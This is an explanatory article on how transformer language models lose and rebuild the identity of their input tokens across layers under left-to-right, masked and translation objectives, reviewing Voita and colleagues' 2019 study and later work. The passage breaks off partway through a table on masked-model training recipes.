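# How language models lose and rebuild the identity of their input tokens across layers, and how the training objective matters

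## Hidden states, token identity and the three objectives

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position, it holds a vector, which is a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and every layer updates that vector. The vector at a position after a given layer is called its hidden state. Before the first layer, the vector encodes which token is at that position (the token identity) and where the position is in the text. After the last layer, the vector has to serve the task the network was trained on, which may require little information about the original token.

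Researchers have asked how much of the token identity survives between these two ends, and whether the training task determines this. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained one architecture on three tasks. They reported that left-to-right language models progressively discard the current token, that masked language models lose part of it and rebuild it near the output, and that translation encoders keep most of it. Later experiments confirm some of these findings and contradict others, and much of the disagreement arises because researchers mean different things when they say that a vector "contains" a token.

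### One sentence through a transformer

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "Thanks for all the", which a left-to-right model should continue with a word such as "fish". A tokenizer turns the words into vocabulary numbers, in their illustration 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number selects a row of the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary item, and that row is the token embedding. The row for "the" is the same wherever the word occurs, so the model adds a position embedding, a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. (Some models encode position in the attention step instead.) The sum of the two vectors goes into the first layer. At this point, one can still recover the token by subtracting the position embedding and finding the matching row in the embedding matrix.

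Each layer begins with attention, which mixes information across positions. From the state at the fourth position, "the", the layer computes a query vector. From every position within reach it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the key length dₖ, gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output of attention at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

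aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer. Each layer of that model runs eight of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel on vectors of 512 numbers, and a learned matrix combines their outputs. After one layer, the state at "the" can therefore also hold information about "Thanks" and "all".

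Next, the feed-forward step applies a small two-layer network to each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It can only transform information already at that position. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only component that brings in information from other positions.

The attention and feed-forward steps each add their output to the vector, so the state after a layer is the state before it plus both outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and point out that information stays in it unless a later layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints of such deletion in heads and neurons that seem to read something from the stream and write back its negative. So if a deep state no longer shows its token, either some layer has cancelled the embedding or later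 additions have outweighed it. Transformers also rescale their vectors (layer normalization). The 2017 design does this after each addition, so its stream is a sum only up to repeated rescaling. Most current models normalize the input to each step instead, which leaves the sum unchanged.

To make a prediction, the model takes the dot product of a final state with a vector for every vocabulary item and turns the scores into probabilities with another softmax. These vectors are commonly the rows of the input embedding matrix. For "Thanks for all the", the final state at the fourth position should then score high against the row for "fish". That state began as the row for "the" and has to end up pointing towards a different row, which is the most obvious reason to expect a left-to-right model to lose the identity of its current token. But the current token is also evidence about the next one.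 Elhage and colleagues note that even a model with no layers, only an embedding and a readout, can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

### What each objective demands

The three training objectives differ in what the network receives, in what it must produce, and in the state from which the prediction comes.

| | Left-to-right language model | Masked language model | Translation encoder |
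|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The tokens so far | A text with some tokens hidden or altered | The whole source sentence |
| Label | The next token | The original token | None of its own |
| State that yields the prediction | The final state one position before the label | The final state at the label's own position | A final state of the decoder |
| Reach of attention | The same and earlier positions | All positions | All source positions |

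In left-to-right training, the label at every position is the next token, so in a text that begins "Thanks for all", the label for "Thanks" is "for". A causal mask sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Without the mask, the model could copy each label from the next position instead of predicting it.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted attention in both directions. This rules out next-token prediction, because over several layers a word could indirectly "see itself" through its neighbours. They instead pick 15% of the tokens at random and train the model to predict each original token from the final state at the same position. Of the picked tokens, they replace 80% with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leave 10% unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of *Speech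 and Language Processing*, give the example "lunch was delicious", where the last word is replaced with the mask symbol or "gasp", or stays "delicious".

In this recipe, only the chosen positions count in the loss. Among those that still show an ordinary word, about half show the right word and half a random one, and the model has no marker to distinguish them. Copying the visible word to the output would be wrong about half the time, so the model does better if it first checks the word against its context. But a visible word is still far better evidence than a mask symbol, so a model that discarded its identity entirely would lose accuracy too.

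A translation model has an encoder stack, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder stack, which writes the target sentence one token at a time. Each decoder layer contains an extra attention step whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder's final states. Only the decoder outputs word probabilities, and Voita and colleagues stress that the model does not predict an output word from any single encoder state. Training still shapes the encoder, because the two stacks learn jointly to make the correct output likely given the input, as the architecture catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) explains. To write "poisson" when translating "Thanks for all the fish" into French, the decoder needs the information that the source contains "fish". The obvious place to keep that information is the position of "fish", but the loss would be just as low if the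 encoder moved it elsewhere and the decoder learned to look there.

The left-to-right model differs from the other two in both its label and the reach of its attention, so any difference between its results and a masked model's could come from either. Masked models and translation encoders have the same reach, so comparing those two gives better evidence about the objective.

### Mutual information and the bottleneck

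Mutual information puts a number on how much a hidden state reveals about its token. Write X for the token at a position and Z for the hidden state there, and treat the possible states as a finite list. The formula, in the form that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek used in *The information bottleneck method* (1999), is

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) log₂ [ p(z | x) / p(z) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of a token x and a state z, and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. The ratio compares how often a state occurs with a given token and how often it occurs overall. If the token makes no difference to the state, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the state carries no information about the token.

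Suppose a position holds "is", "are", "was" or "were", each with probability 1/4. If each word leads to its own state, then p(z | x) = 1 and p(z) = 1/4 for each pair that occurs, and the sum is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is all the information needed to identify the word. If a layer instead maps "is" and "are" to one state and "was" and "were" to another, each state occurs half the time and the sum falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The verb's tense can still be recovered from the state, but not whether it is singular or plural. A layer that merged "is" with "was" and "are" with "were" would also leave 1 bit, so the sum alone doesn't show which distinction survived. With 30,000 equally likely tokens, the size of BERT's vocabulary, each token would carry just under 15 bits. Real text carries less per token because some tokens are much more common than others.

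Which distinctions ought a summary to keep? Tishby and colleagues answered by bringing in another variable Y, the thing one wants to predict. A good summary Z of an input X holds as much information about Y as possible and as little as possible about X otherwise, which comes down to minimizing

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The number β sets the trade-off between the two. At β = 0 the best summary is the same for every input, and as β grows the summary can become arbitrarily detailed. The paper uses speech as an example, where a transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave but keeps all the words. In the four-verb example, if Y is the tense of the sentence, the 1-bit state is ideal because the missing bit isn't needed to determine the tense.

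In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied this to deep networks and argued that successive layers should discard input detail that is irrelevant to the label. Voita and colleagues extended the idea to single tokens, adding that a token's state has two uses. It helps to predict the label, and attention uses it to build the states of other tokens. Once a left-to-right model has read "the" and predicted "fish" as the next token, it may have little further use for "the" at that position, but the states at later positions may still depend on that information. A language model's final states only have to predict the label, since no attention step follows. A translation encoder's final states have no label and exist only for the decoder to attend to.

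This is a guide to what one might expect, but it is contested. As *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) notes, Saxe and colleagues argued in 2019 that the best-known results on compression in deep networks depended on the particular set-up used and do not hold in general. The three losses also score predictions and contain no term that rewards forgetting, so a network can keep useless detail as long as it does not make the predictions worse.

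### Whole layers and single positions

Processing a signal cannot add information about its source. By the data processing inequality, if Z₂ depends on X only through Z₁, then I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁). If "is" and "are" produce the same hidden state, the input word cannot be recovered from that state alone in any later layer.

Tishby and Zaslavsky apply the inequality to networks in which each layer takes its input only from the layer below, and conclude that information lost in one layer cannot return in a higher one. A transformer fits that description as long as one takes each layer whole. Let Hₗ stand for the states of all positions together after layer l. The next layer computes Hₗ₊₁ from Hₗ and from nothing else, so for the token X at any position

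I(X; Hₗ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Hₗ)

and with depth the information can stay level or fall, never rise.

The premise fails for a single position, because the new state at position i depends on the old state at i and also, through attention, on the old states of other positions, which may supply what the state at i had lost. Take "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", another sentence from Jurafsky and Martin. Suppose that after some layer the state at the verb records only that the word is "is" or "are", while the state at "keys" records a plural noun. If attention carries the plural over to the verb's position, the next state there can single out "are". In text where the subject always settles the number of the verb, the information at that position rises from 1 bit back to 2. The layer as a whole has gained no information, since the state at "keys" already contained the plural. Voita and colleagues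 reason that because a fall followed by a rise is impossible for an entire layer, one at a single position suggests that the extra information came from other tokens in the context.

Other positions can help because they hold a copy of the token that attention took from position i in an earlier layer, or because they hold words that make the token predictable, as "keys" does for "are". Both are possible when attention runs in both directions. Causal attention rules out the copy, because positions to the left of i never receive anything from i, and positions to the right cannot send anything back to it. In a left-to-right model, then, only predictability from the preceding words can raise the figure. If the preceding words are held fixed, the state at i after each layer depends only on the state at i one layer below, so the information about its token cannot grow. Masked models and translation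 encoders do not have this limit, so some of the contrast between them and left-to-right models may come from the attention pattern rather than the objective.

### Present and readable

Mutual information counts any difference between states, however small. Suppose the states for "is" and "are" agree in 511 of their 512 numbers and differ only in the sixth decimal place of the last. Exact arithmetic could still tell the two words apart, but many practical methods would treat the states as identical.

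The arrangement of the states can hide information just as well. A word has many states, one for each context. Suppose the states of "is" lie at two opposite corners of a square and the states of "are" at the other two. The corner determines the word, but no straight line separates the two words, and the best line gets three of the four corners right. A single artificial neuron has the same limitation because it can only separate its inputs with a flat boundary. Tishby and Zaslavsky also point out that the raw input to a network contains more information about the label than the hidden layers do, but in a form too complex to generalize from. The layers would therefore serve no purpose if only the amount of information mattered.

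Experiments usually measure decodability, meaning how well a stated method recovers a property from hidden states. The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as token identity or part of speech, from the hidden states that a frozen, trained network produces on a body of text. A high score on fresh examples shows that the hidden states contain the property in a form the classifier can use, but not that the network itself uses it. A low score is weaker evidence that the property is absent, since a different classifier might recover it.

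Estimates of mutual information have a similar weakness. Real hidden states are vectors of continuous numbers that hardly ever repeat exactly, so one way to apply the formula is to group similar states into clusters first. Because the clusters are computed from the states, the data processing inequality implies that they cannot carry more information about the token than the states did, although an estimate from limited data can err in either direction. Two tokens with distinct states may also share a cluster. A measured loss of token identity is therefore compatible with proofs that the input remains exactly recoverable.

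## The 2019 experiment: one architecture, three objectives

Before 2019, researchers had trained probes on models with different objectives and found unexplained patterns. Blevins and colleagues found that probes on recurrent language models predicted grammatical constituents more accurately up to a certain layer and less accurately after it, while in translation encoders accuracy kept rising to the top layer. Voita and colleagues suspected that the training task determines what information a token's state loses and gains across layers. To test this, they kept the architecture and the text the same and changed the task.

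### One recipe, three models

All three models follow the base transformer of 2017, which has six layers. The feed-forward step in each layer widens a state from 512 to 2,048 numbers, then narrows it back to 512. Each language model is one such stack. The translation model also has a six-layer decoder, but Voita and colleagues analysed only its encoder, so they could compare states of the same size at every layer from stacks of the same shape.

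The text comes from the news translation task of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. One series of experiments uses 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, and another uses 40.8 million English–French pairs. The language models train only on the English sentences. Before training, the researchers removed 2.8 million randomly chosen pairs from the French set and kept the English sentences from those pairs for the analysis.

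All three models share an English vocabulary of about 32,000 subwords, built with byte-pair encoding, which splits uncommon words into more common pieces. With separate vocabularies, one model might treat a word as a single token and another might treat it as two, so the models would have different token identities to lose. The models also share their parameter initialization. Voita and colleagues repeated the experiments with other random initializations and with smaller training sets, down to 2.5 million sentence pairs, and report that their findings held each time. Their plots show the models trained on the full German set.

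### From hidden states to bits

Applying the formula for mutual information to continuous states requires grouping them first. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did this by dividing each neuron's output range into bins and treating two states as equal if all their neurons fell into the same bins. Their networks had at most 12 neurons per layer. With 512 neurons, even two bins per neuron give 2⁵¹² possible combinations, so practically every state would be in a group of its own.

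Voita and colleagues therefore clustered whole vectors. They took the 1,000 most frequent subwords and collected the hidden states of 5 million occurrences, at each layer of each model. They then sorted these states into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places a given number of centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. They used the mini-batch version, which updates the centres from small samples. (The paper also gives the setting k = 100, without explaining how it fits with 10,000 clusters.)

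The cluster label C then replaces the hidden state. Counting how often each token X falls in each cluster gives the probabilities, and putting these into the same formula as before gives the estimate.

The result is the uncertainty about the token before one knows the cluster, minus the average uncertainty afterwards. A cluster that contains only states of "is" leaves no uncertainty, while one split equally between "is" and "are" leaves one bit. With 1,000 subwords, the estimate is at most log₂ 1,000, or just under 10 bits, and uneven word frequencies lower that maximum.

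There are ten clusters for every subword, so a token can occupy several of them, perhaps one for each typical context, without lowering the estimate. The estimate falls only when different tokens share clusters.

Limited data also inflates the estimate of information. The table of tokens against clusters has 10 million cells, twice the number of token occurrences. Even if the states at some layer carried no information about the token, a cluster of 500 states would contain a chance selection of the 1,000 subwords, and the formula would count that selection as information. This error is largest where tokens mix the most, so it makes a fall in the curve look shallower than it is.

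The researchers gave the masked model ordinary text with no tokens masked, so the token at each position was also the one the model should predict there.

### The three curves

In the left-to-right model, information about the current token falls from each layer to the next. It also falls in the translation encoder, but much less sharply. In the masked model, it falls at first and then recovers in the top two of the six layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

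The first two curves matched their expectations, but they describe the masked model's curve as the most surprising of the three.

The causal mask alone does not explain the fall in the left-to-right model. It prevents a state from recovering its token from other positions, but it doesn't make any layer discard the token. A left-to-right model could in principle carry every token unchanged to the top layer and use other directions of the vector for its prediction. Something in the training must have favoured a different arrangement, or at least one in which tokens no longer form separate clusters.

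### Nearest neighbours among confusable words

A second check uses neither clusters nor mutual information. Voita and colleagues picked 100 random word types from the 5,000 most frequent and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. (The appendix gives the number of groups as 200, not 100.) For each word, they found the ten tokens with the most similar embeddings and added 9,000 occurrences of those. For "is", these tokens include "are", "was" and "were".

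Each group contains 10,000 states. For each state of the chosen word, the researchers found the closest other states in the group and calculated the share that belonged to the same word. If a layer had lost every difference between the chosen word and the others, the share would be about 10%, because 999 of the other 9,999 states belong to the chosen word. If the layer kept the chosen word's states fully separate from the rest, the share would be 100%.

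The resulting plot closely resembles the mutual information plot, with the same three shapes, so the curves are probably not caused by the number of clusters or the sparse table. The check also covers somewhat rarer words. But both methods measure similarity by the distance between states, so they would miss the same things. The test also differs slightly between the three models, because the confusable tokens come from each model's own embeddings.

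The researchers also plotted the states of "is", "are", "was" and "were" in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The four verbs mix in both the left-to-right model and the translation encoder, so the translation encoder does not keep all similar words apart, despite its gentler curve.

### Distances between objectives

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples of high-dimensional vectors, so they used a more established tool for the rest of the study. It compares all the states of one layer with all the states of another, regardless of what the states encode.

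Suppose two models read the same sentences, and one records the state of every token at layer 3 of each. It would be pointless to compare the two sets number by number, because nothing ties the 17th number in one model to the 17th in the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead looks for a weighted sum of the numbers in the first model and a weighted sum in the second that rise and fall together across the tokens as closely as possible. With the states in two matrices L₁ and L₂, centred so that each row averages zero, it picks the weights w and s that maximize

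ρ = ⟨wᵀL₁, sᵀL₂⟩ / (‖wᵀL₁‖ · ‖sᵀL₂‖)

It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has one correlation, between 0 and 1, for each dimension. If one model's states are a rotated, stretched or shifted copy of the other's, every correlation is 1.

The obvious summary is the average of these correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found a problem with it. Many of the correlations keep changing long after a network's performance has settled, so the directions behind them probably hold noise. The plain average gives those directions the same weight as the ones that matter. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, weights each direction by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for:

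α̃ᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|  and  d(L₁, L₂) = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ

Here hᵢ contains the values of the i-th weighted sum across all tokens, zⱼ contains the values of neuron j, and the αᵢ are the α̃ᵢ rescaled to add up to 1. When Morcos and colleagues mixed a known shared signal with growing amounts of noise, the plain average increasingly underestimated what the two networks had in common, while the weighted average barely changed. The weights come from the first layer only, so the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A.

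Voita and colleagues computed this distance over all tokens of 5,000 sentences, more than 100,000 states. They compared models with different objectives at the same layer, and also models with the same objective but different random initializations. Models with different objectives were much farther apart than models that differed only in initialization, which suggests that the differences between the three curves are not accidents of particular training runs.

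The masked model and the translation encoder are closer to each other than either is to the left-to-right model. The researchers suggest this may be because both models process the whole sentence and their objectives both involve the current token, which one has to reconstruct and the other has to translate.

They also used PWCCA to measure the distance between neighbouring layers of the same model. In the translation encoder, each layer changes the states less than the one before. The two language models show no steady decline, which fits the idea that these models first take in context and later form a prediction. PWCCA doesn't show which property of the states changed, so these distances support the curves only indirectly.

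### What else changed with the objective

The left-to-right model differs from the other two in both attention pattern and objective, but these can vary separately. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (2022) distinguishes bidirectional attention, where a block of tokens can all attend to each other, from bidirectional context, where a prediction depends on words on both sides. BERT has both and GPT models have neither. A prefix language model has only bidirectional attention, because it predicts the next token but lets the tokens in an opening stretch of the text all attend to each other. The paper finds that the two properties have different effects depending on the use case, and that no single combination is best for everything. A prefix model would have been a useful fourth model in the 2019 experiment. If its states had lost token identity as steeply as the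 left-to-right model's did, one could have attributed the loss to next-token prediction with more confidence.

The masked model and the translation encoder both attend to the whole sentence, yet only the masked model's curve recovers. This contrast is the study's best evidence that the objective matters. But the translation model also has a second stack and learns from German or French sentences that the masked model never sees, while the masked model trains on corrupted input.

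Another experiment in the paper shows that damaged input has an effect of its own. Voita and colleagues measured a token's influence by blocking other tokens from attending to it at one layer and recording how much their states changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation encoder and in all layers of the left-to-right model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When the researchers retrained the translation and left-to-right models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. In this case, a difference that seemed to come from the objectives came from noise in the training input. Voita and colleagues report no such control for the token-identity curves.

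The models also differ in training length. The masked model trained for 1 million steps, following the BERT recipe, while the other two trained until they converged. Each step covers about 15,000 source tokens, so the masked model read about 15 billion tokens, counting repeats, and predicted 15% of them, or about 2.25 billion. A left-to-right model predicts every token and would make that many predictions in 150,000 steps, so equal step counts would not clearly have been fairer. But training itself seems to make token identity harder to recover. Voita and colleagues cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that a word's identity can be read more accurately from untrained recurrent networks than from trained ones. Without measurements from several points in training, one can't tell how much of the difference between the models comes from training length.

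The estimate also covers only 1,000 of about 32,000 subwords. These make up a large part of running text, but they are not typical of the vocabulary. Using PWCCA, the study found that frequent tokens change more than rare ones in every layer of the translation encoder and the left-to-right model, although the gap fades towards the top of the left-to-right model. A typical vocabulary item may therefore keep its identity better than the curves suggest. The nearest-neighbour check goes down to rank 5,000, which leaves out most of the vocabulary.

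### What clusters can register

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, found a more basic limit on what the estimate measures when they looked at earlier experiments that had used bins. They considered networks without internal randomness whose neurons apply a strictly increasing function. For practically every choice of weights, such a network sends different inputs to different states. If the inputs come from a finite list, the true mutual information between input and layer then equals the full entropy of the input at every layer and throughout training, so a fall in the estimate can't reflect a fall in the true value.

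The binned estimates in those experiments did fall, which Goldfeld and colleagues attribute to the size of the bins. When they made the bins smaller and smaller in one of the original set-ups, which had 4,096 equally likely inputs, the curves converged to the natural logarithm of 4,096 (about 8.3), the total information in the input. They argue that the coarser estimates still measure how tightly the states cluster, and that this clustering is a real effect of training.

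Their theorem does not cover transformers directly, because the feed-forward steps of the 2017 design use a function that is flat for negative inputs. The lesson still applies, however, to an estimate based on 10,000 clusters. Such an estimate reflects whether a token's states lie close together and apart from those of other tokens, but not finer differences, whatever they encode.

Large differences in other information, such as context, can also hide the token. Suppose the states of "is" and "are" differ by 1 along one direction, while context spreads them over a range of 100 along several others. K-means will then place its centres according to context, and the two words will share clusters even though a simple probe could separate them perfectly. The left-to-right model's curve could fall because differences in context grow until they outweigh those between tokens, even though the states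 still encode the token.

The recovery in the masked model is open to the same doubt. Voita and colleagues take it as a sign that the state regained information from other tokens. That inference rests on the data processing inequality, which holds for true mutual information, but an estimate from clusters can also rise when a layer amplifies an existing difference. If a later layer increased the distance between "is" and "are" from 1 to 200 along the direction that separates them, the words would fall into separate clusters again without any information from other tokens. The nearest-neighbour check can't settle this because it also relies on distance. That would take a method that can learn which directions to look at, such as a trained probe or projection.

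The curves are still informative. They show whether tokens dominate the arrangement of the model's states, and the three objectives clearly lead to different arrangements. But saying that a model "loses the token" claims more than the measurement supports.

### Do masked models pretrain better because they keep the token?

Voita and colleagues used their results to explain a practical observation. For *BERT*, Devlin and colleagues had also trained a left-to-right model on the same data as the masked model and fine-tuned it in the same way, by training it further on each test task. It did worse than the masked model on every task, with large drops in paraphrase detection and question answering. Devlin and colleagues attributed the drop in question answering to the left-to-right restriction, which they had kept during fine-tuning. Because of it, the state of a word in a passage contained no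 information about the words after it.

Voita and colleagues accept this reason and add another. They propose that left-to-right models represent later tokens badly because they can't see them, and the current token badly because they discard information about it through the layers. Masked models would then transfer better because their final states contain information about both. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't fine-tune any of their models to test it.

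Two studies from 2025 compared the objectives under much tighter control. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on 100 billion tokens, with the same text in the same order. During fine-tuning, they let all models attend in both directions, which removes the handicap from the BERT comparison at that stage. These are the average scores for the models with 610 million parameters, where the masked one trained with 40% of its tokens hidden:

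| Type of task | Masked | Left-to-right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences or sentence pairs | 87.00 | 83.58 |
| Question answering | 62.77 | 42.09 |
| Retrieving documents | 79.55 | 76.20 |
| Labelling single tokens | 92.21 | 92.69 |

The last row bears most directly on the hypothesis. The task is to mark which tokens belong to the name of a person, place or organization, and the word itself is an important clue. If left-to-right training made a model worse at representing the current token, we would expect the left-to-right model to score lower here, but it scores slightly higher. The lead is fragile, since a masked model with 20% of its tokens hidden scores 92.79, and at the other two model sizes the left-to-right model and the masked model with 40% hidden score practically the same. Still, even equal scores give some reason to doubt that left-to-right training weakens the representation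 of the current token.

Question answering also suggests that the left-to-right model's weakness lies more in its use of context than in its handling of the current token. The models again had to label individual tokens, this time to mark where the answer lies in a passage, and the left-to-right model fell 20 points behind. Finding an answer depends on relating a word to the question and to the rest of the passage, in both directions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues similarly suggest that labelling names relies less on context from both sides, but they leave this for others to test.

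This evidence is still indirect, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The token's identity is always available at the bottom of the network, so a model whose top layers used to drop it can learn to carry it upwards if the new task rewards that. A model can therefore score well after fine-tuning even if its top layers had lost much of the token's identity before.

The study also suggests that the unequal training lengths in the 2019 experiment may have affected its results. In sentence classification, the left-to-right model scored higher than the masked model after 2,000 steps (73.61 to 68.23) but lower after 40,000 (83.48 to 86.40). The best results came from combining the objectives. With the total fixed at 42,000 steps, 10,000 steps of left-to-right training followed by 32,000 of masked training reached 87.85, compared with 87.00 for masked training alone.

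Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, doubt that this last result holds at scale. They trained pairs of models that differ only in objective and attention pattern, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their masked model with 150 million parameters scores 89.2 and their left-to-right model with 400 million scores 88.2. They then gave the finished left-to-right models up to 50 billion tokens of masked training, but this did not close the gap. They suspect that left-to-right training looked good in the smaller study because it learns from every token, which helps most when training data is limited.

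Differences in method may partly explain the disagreement. For the switch, Weller and colleagues used a variant of masked training in which the model predicts a hidden token from the state one position earlier, as a left-to-right model does. No state is trained to predict the token at its own position. If rebuilding the token there is part of what makes masked models good at these tasks, the converted models had little training that would teach them to do it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues switched to ordinary masked training, and in most runs they switched before the first phase had fully settled.

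Unlike the previous two studies, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) examine what happens inside the layers in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*. They took fully trained masked models and adapted them to biomedical text. Some models continued with masked training throughout, while others switched to left-to-right training and then returned to masked training for a tenth as long. The detour raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points in French and by 0.3 to 0.8 points in English.

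To find out which layers the detour had changed, the researchers compared layers with CKA, a similarity measure from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that, like PWCCA, runs from 0 to 1. As a control, they compared two masked models that differed only in their random seed. The detour made 5 to 44 times as much difference as the seed in the lowest eight layers, and about as much in the middle and upper layers. Freezing the low layers during the detour lowered the 22-layer model's average French score from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the 58.9 of masked training alone. Freezing layers in the middle lowered it by only 0.4 points.

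Both sets of models finished with masked training, so the experiment concerns traces of an earlier objective rather than repeating the 2019 comparison. It shows that some effects of an objective persist after the objective changes, and that they can appear far below the top layers, where the 2019 curves separate most clearly. CKA, like PWCCA, doesn't measure whether the change involves token identity.

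The more than 200 checkpoints that Weller and colleagues released, along with the training data in the order the models saw it, make a direct test possible. One could train the same probe for token identity on every layer of a matched pair and track the results for both models through training. This would address the unequal training lengths and the missing rare tokens, but the two models would still differ in both attention pattern and objective. Weller and colleagues' own case study instead examines gender bias by comparing which pronouns the models of each size predict.

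## Masked language models: losing the token and rebuilding it

The masked model in the 2019 experiment lost part of each token's identity and rebuilt it near the top, even though every token was visible and the model could have copied each one perfectly to the output. The training recipe may explain why it didn't just copy them. A later experiment that varied the recipe supports part of this explanation and corrects another part.

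### The training rule in numbers

BERT's training procedure selects, on average, 150 of every 1,000 tokens for prediction. It replaces 120 of these with the mask symbol and 15 with random tokens, and leaves 15 unchanged. The other 850 also stay unchanged, but the model's output at those positions doesn't count toward the loss.

An ordinary token is therefore visible at 880 positions, and it is wrong at only 15 of them (1.7%). At the 30 visible positions that count in the loss (the scored ones), it is wrong half the time. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, "my dog is hairy" may become "my dog is apple", and the model should answer "hairy" whether or not the word was replaced. They kept some selected tokens unchanged to bias the state towards the word that is actually there.

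The even odds are only an average, and context settles most individual cases. Let p be the probability that the context alone gives to the visible token, and suppose the random tokens come evenly from a vocabulary of V items. By Bayes' rule, the visible token at a scored position is right with a probability of about

p / (p + 1/V)

BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 items. If the context gives "hairy" a probability of 1%, a visible "hairy" is the original token 99.7% of the time. If the context gives "apple" a probability of one in a million, a visible "apple" is the original token about 3% of the time. A good model should therefore keep the visible token unless the context makes it very unlikely.

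Measured losses are consistent with this account. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) report in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that the loss on unchanged tokens is very small, while the loss on random tokens is slightly higher than on mask symbols. A random word can mislead the model because, unlike a mask symbol, it doesn't show that the original word is missing. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020), which tracked ALBERT, a variant of BERT, during training, found that the model learned to reproduce visible tokens sooner and more accurately than it learned to predict masked ones.

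The explanation for the fall and rise, inferred from the rule, is that the model first compares a visible token with its context and then usually predicts the same token. The input doesn't show which visible positions count toward the loss, so the model should process all of them this way. The rule doesn't require the token to fade in between, because a hidden state could hold both the token and its context.

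If the loss is computed only at mask symbols, the final states at visible positions don't affect it, because nothing uses them. Training therefore does not directly reward the model for rebuilding visible tokens. The model might still rebuild them as a side effect, since each layer applies the same weights at every position and those weights have to turn mask symbols into words.

### When the visible word is wrong

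On ordinary text, the input token and the correct output are the same, so a single curve can't show where the recovered information comes from. Voita and colleagues therefore ran a second test on positions where the training recipe had replaced the original word with a random one. At each layer, they estimated how much information the state carries about each word. Information about the random word falls with depth, while information about the original rises.

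This resolves part of the doubt about whether the main curve rose only because a layer amplified an existing difference. A randomly drawn word contains no trace of the word it replaced, so the masked model must have drawn its information about the original token's identity from the context through attention. At positions that show the right token, amplification may still account for some of the recovery.

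### Between losing and rebuilding

Voita and colleagues also checked what the states have in common while the token is less distinct. For each state, they found the most similar states and measured how often the neighbouring words were the same too. In the masked model, this share rises until the second of six layers and then falls. They suggest the peak may reflect the change from context encoding to token reconstruction.

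The two changes don't happen in exactly the same layers, because token identity recovers only in the top two. Just before those layers, the states seem to group less by their exact neighbours without yet grouping more by their own word. Voita and colleagues call the result of context encoding a more generalized representation of the token. Similarity in grammatical role, which they measured with detailed syntactic labels, also matters less in the higher layers.

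They plotted the states of "is", "are", "was" and "were", masking 15% of the tokens for the masked model, as in training. In the first layer, the masked tokens' states form their own cluster because they all start from the same embedding. In higher layers, the model separates them by verb.

Rare tokens, which change less than frequent ones in the other two models, apparently need larger changes when the masked model rebuilds them.

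The formula offers a possible reason. Random replacement produces rare tokens far more often than real text does. For example, a token that occurs once in 300,000 words of running text is ten times rarer than the average item in BERT's vocabulary. Before the model uses any context, p is 1/300,000, so when this token appears at a scored position, it is the original token only one time in eleven. The model may therefore need more support from context to restore a rare token.

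The same reasoning applies to how much other positions should rely on a rare token. The token in this example is wrong at about 15% of the visible positions where it appears, scored or not, compared with 1.7% for visible tokens in general. Voita and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the lack of extreme influence in the masked model's lower layers, which is that corrupted input trains the model not to rely on rare tokens before it has processed their context.

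Their word-dropout experiment supports this, because random input tokens removed the extreme influence of rare tokens from the other two models. In earlier work on translation, they found an attention head in the first encoder layer that tends to point to the rarest tokens in a sentence. They now suspect that this head is a product of overfitting.

### Taking the recipe apart

Wettig and colleagues tested the prediction about unscored tokens. They trained four 24-layer masked models and applied the 2019 estimate of mutual information to every layer. The baseline replaced 40% of the tokens with the mask symbol and predicted only those tokens. The other three added unchanged tokens, random tokens or both.

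| Training recipe | Scores unchanged tokens | Uses random tokens | Rebuilds the token in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% mask symbols | No | No | No |
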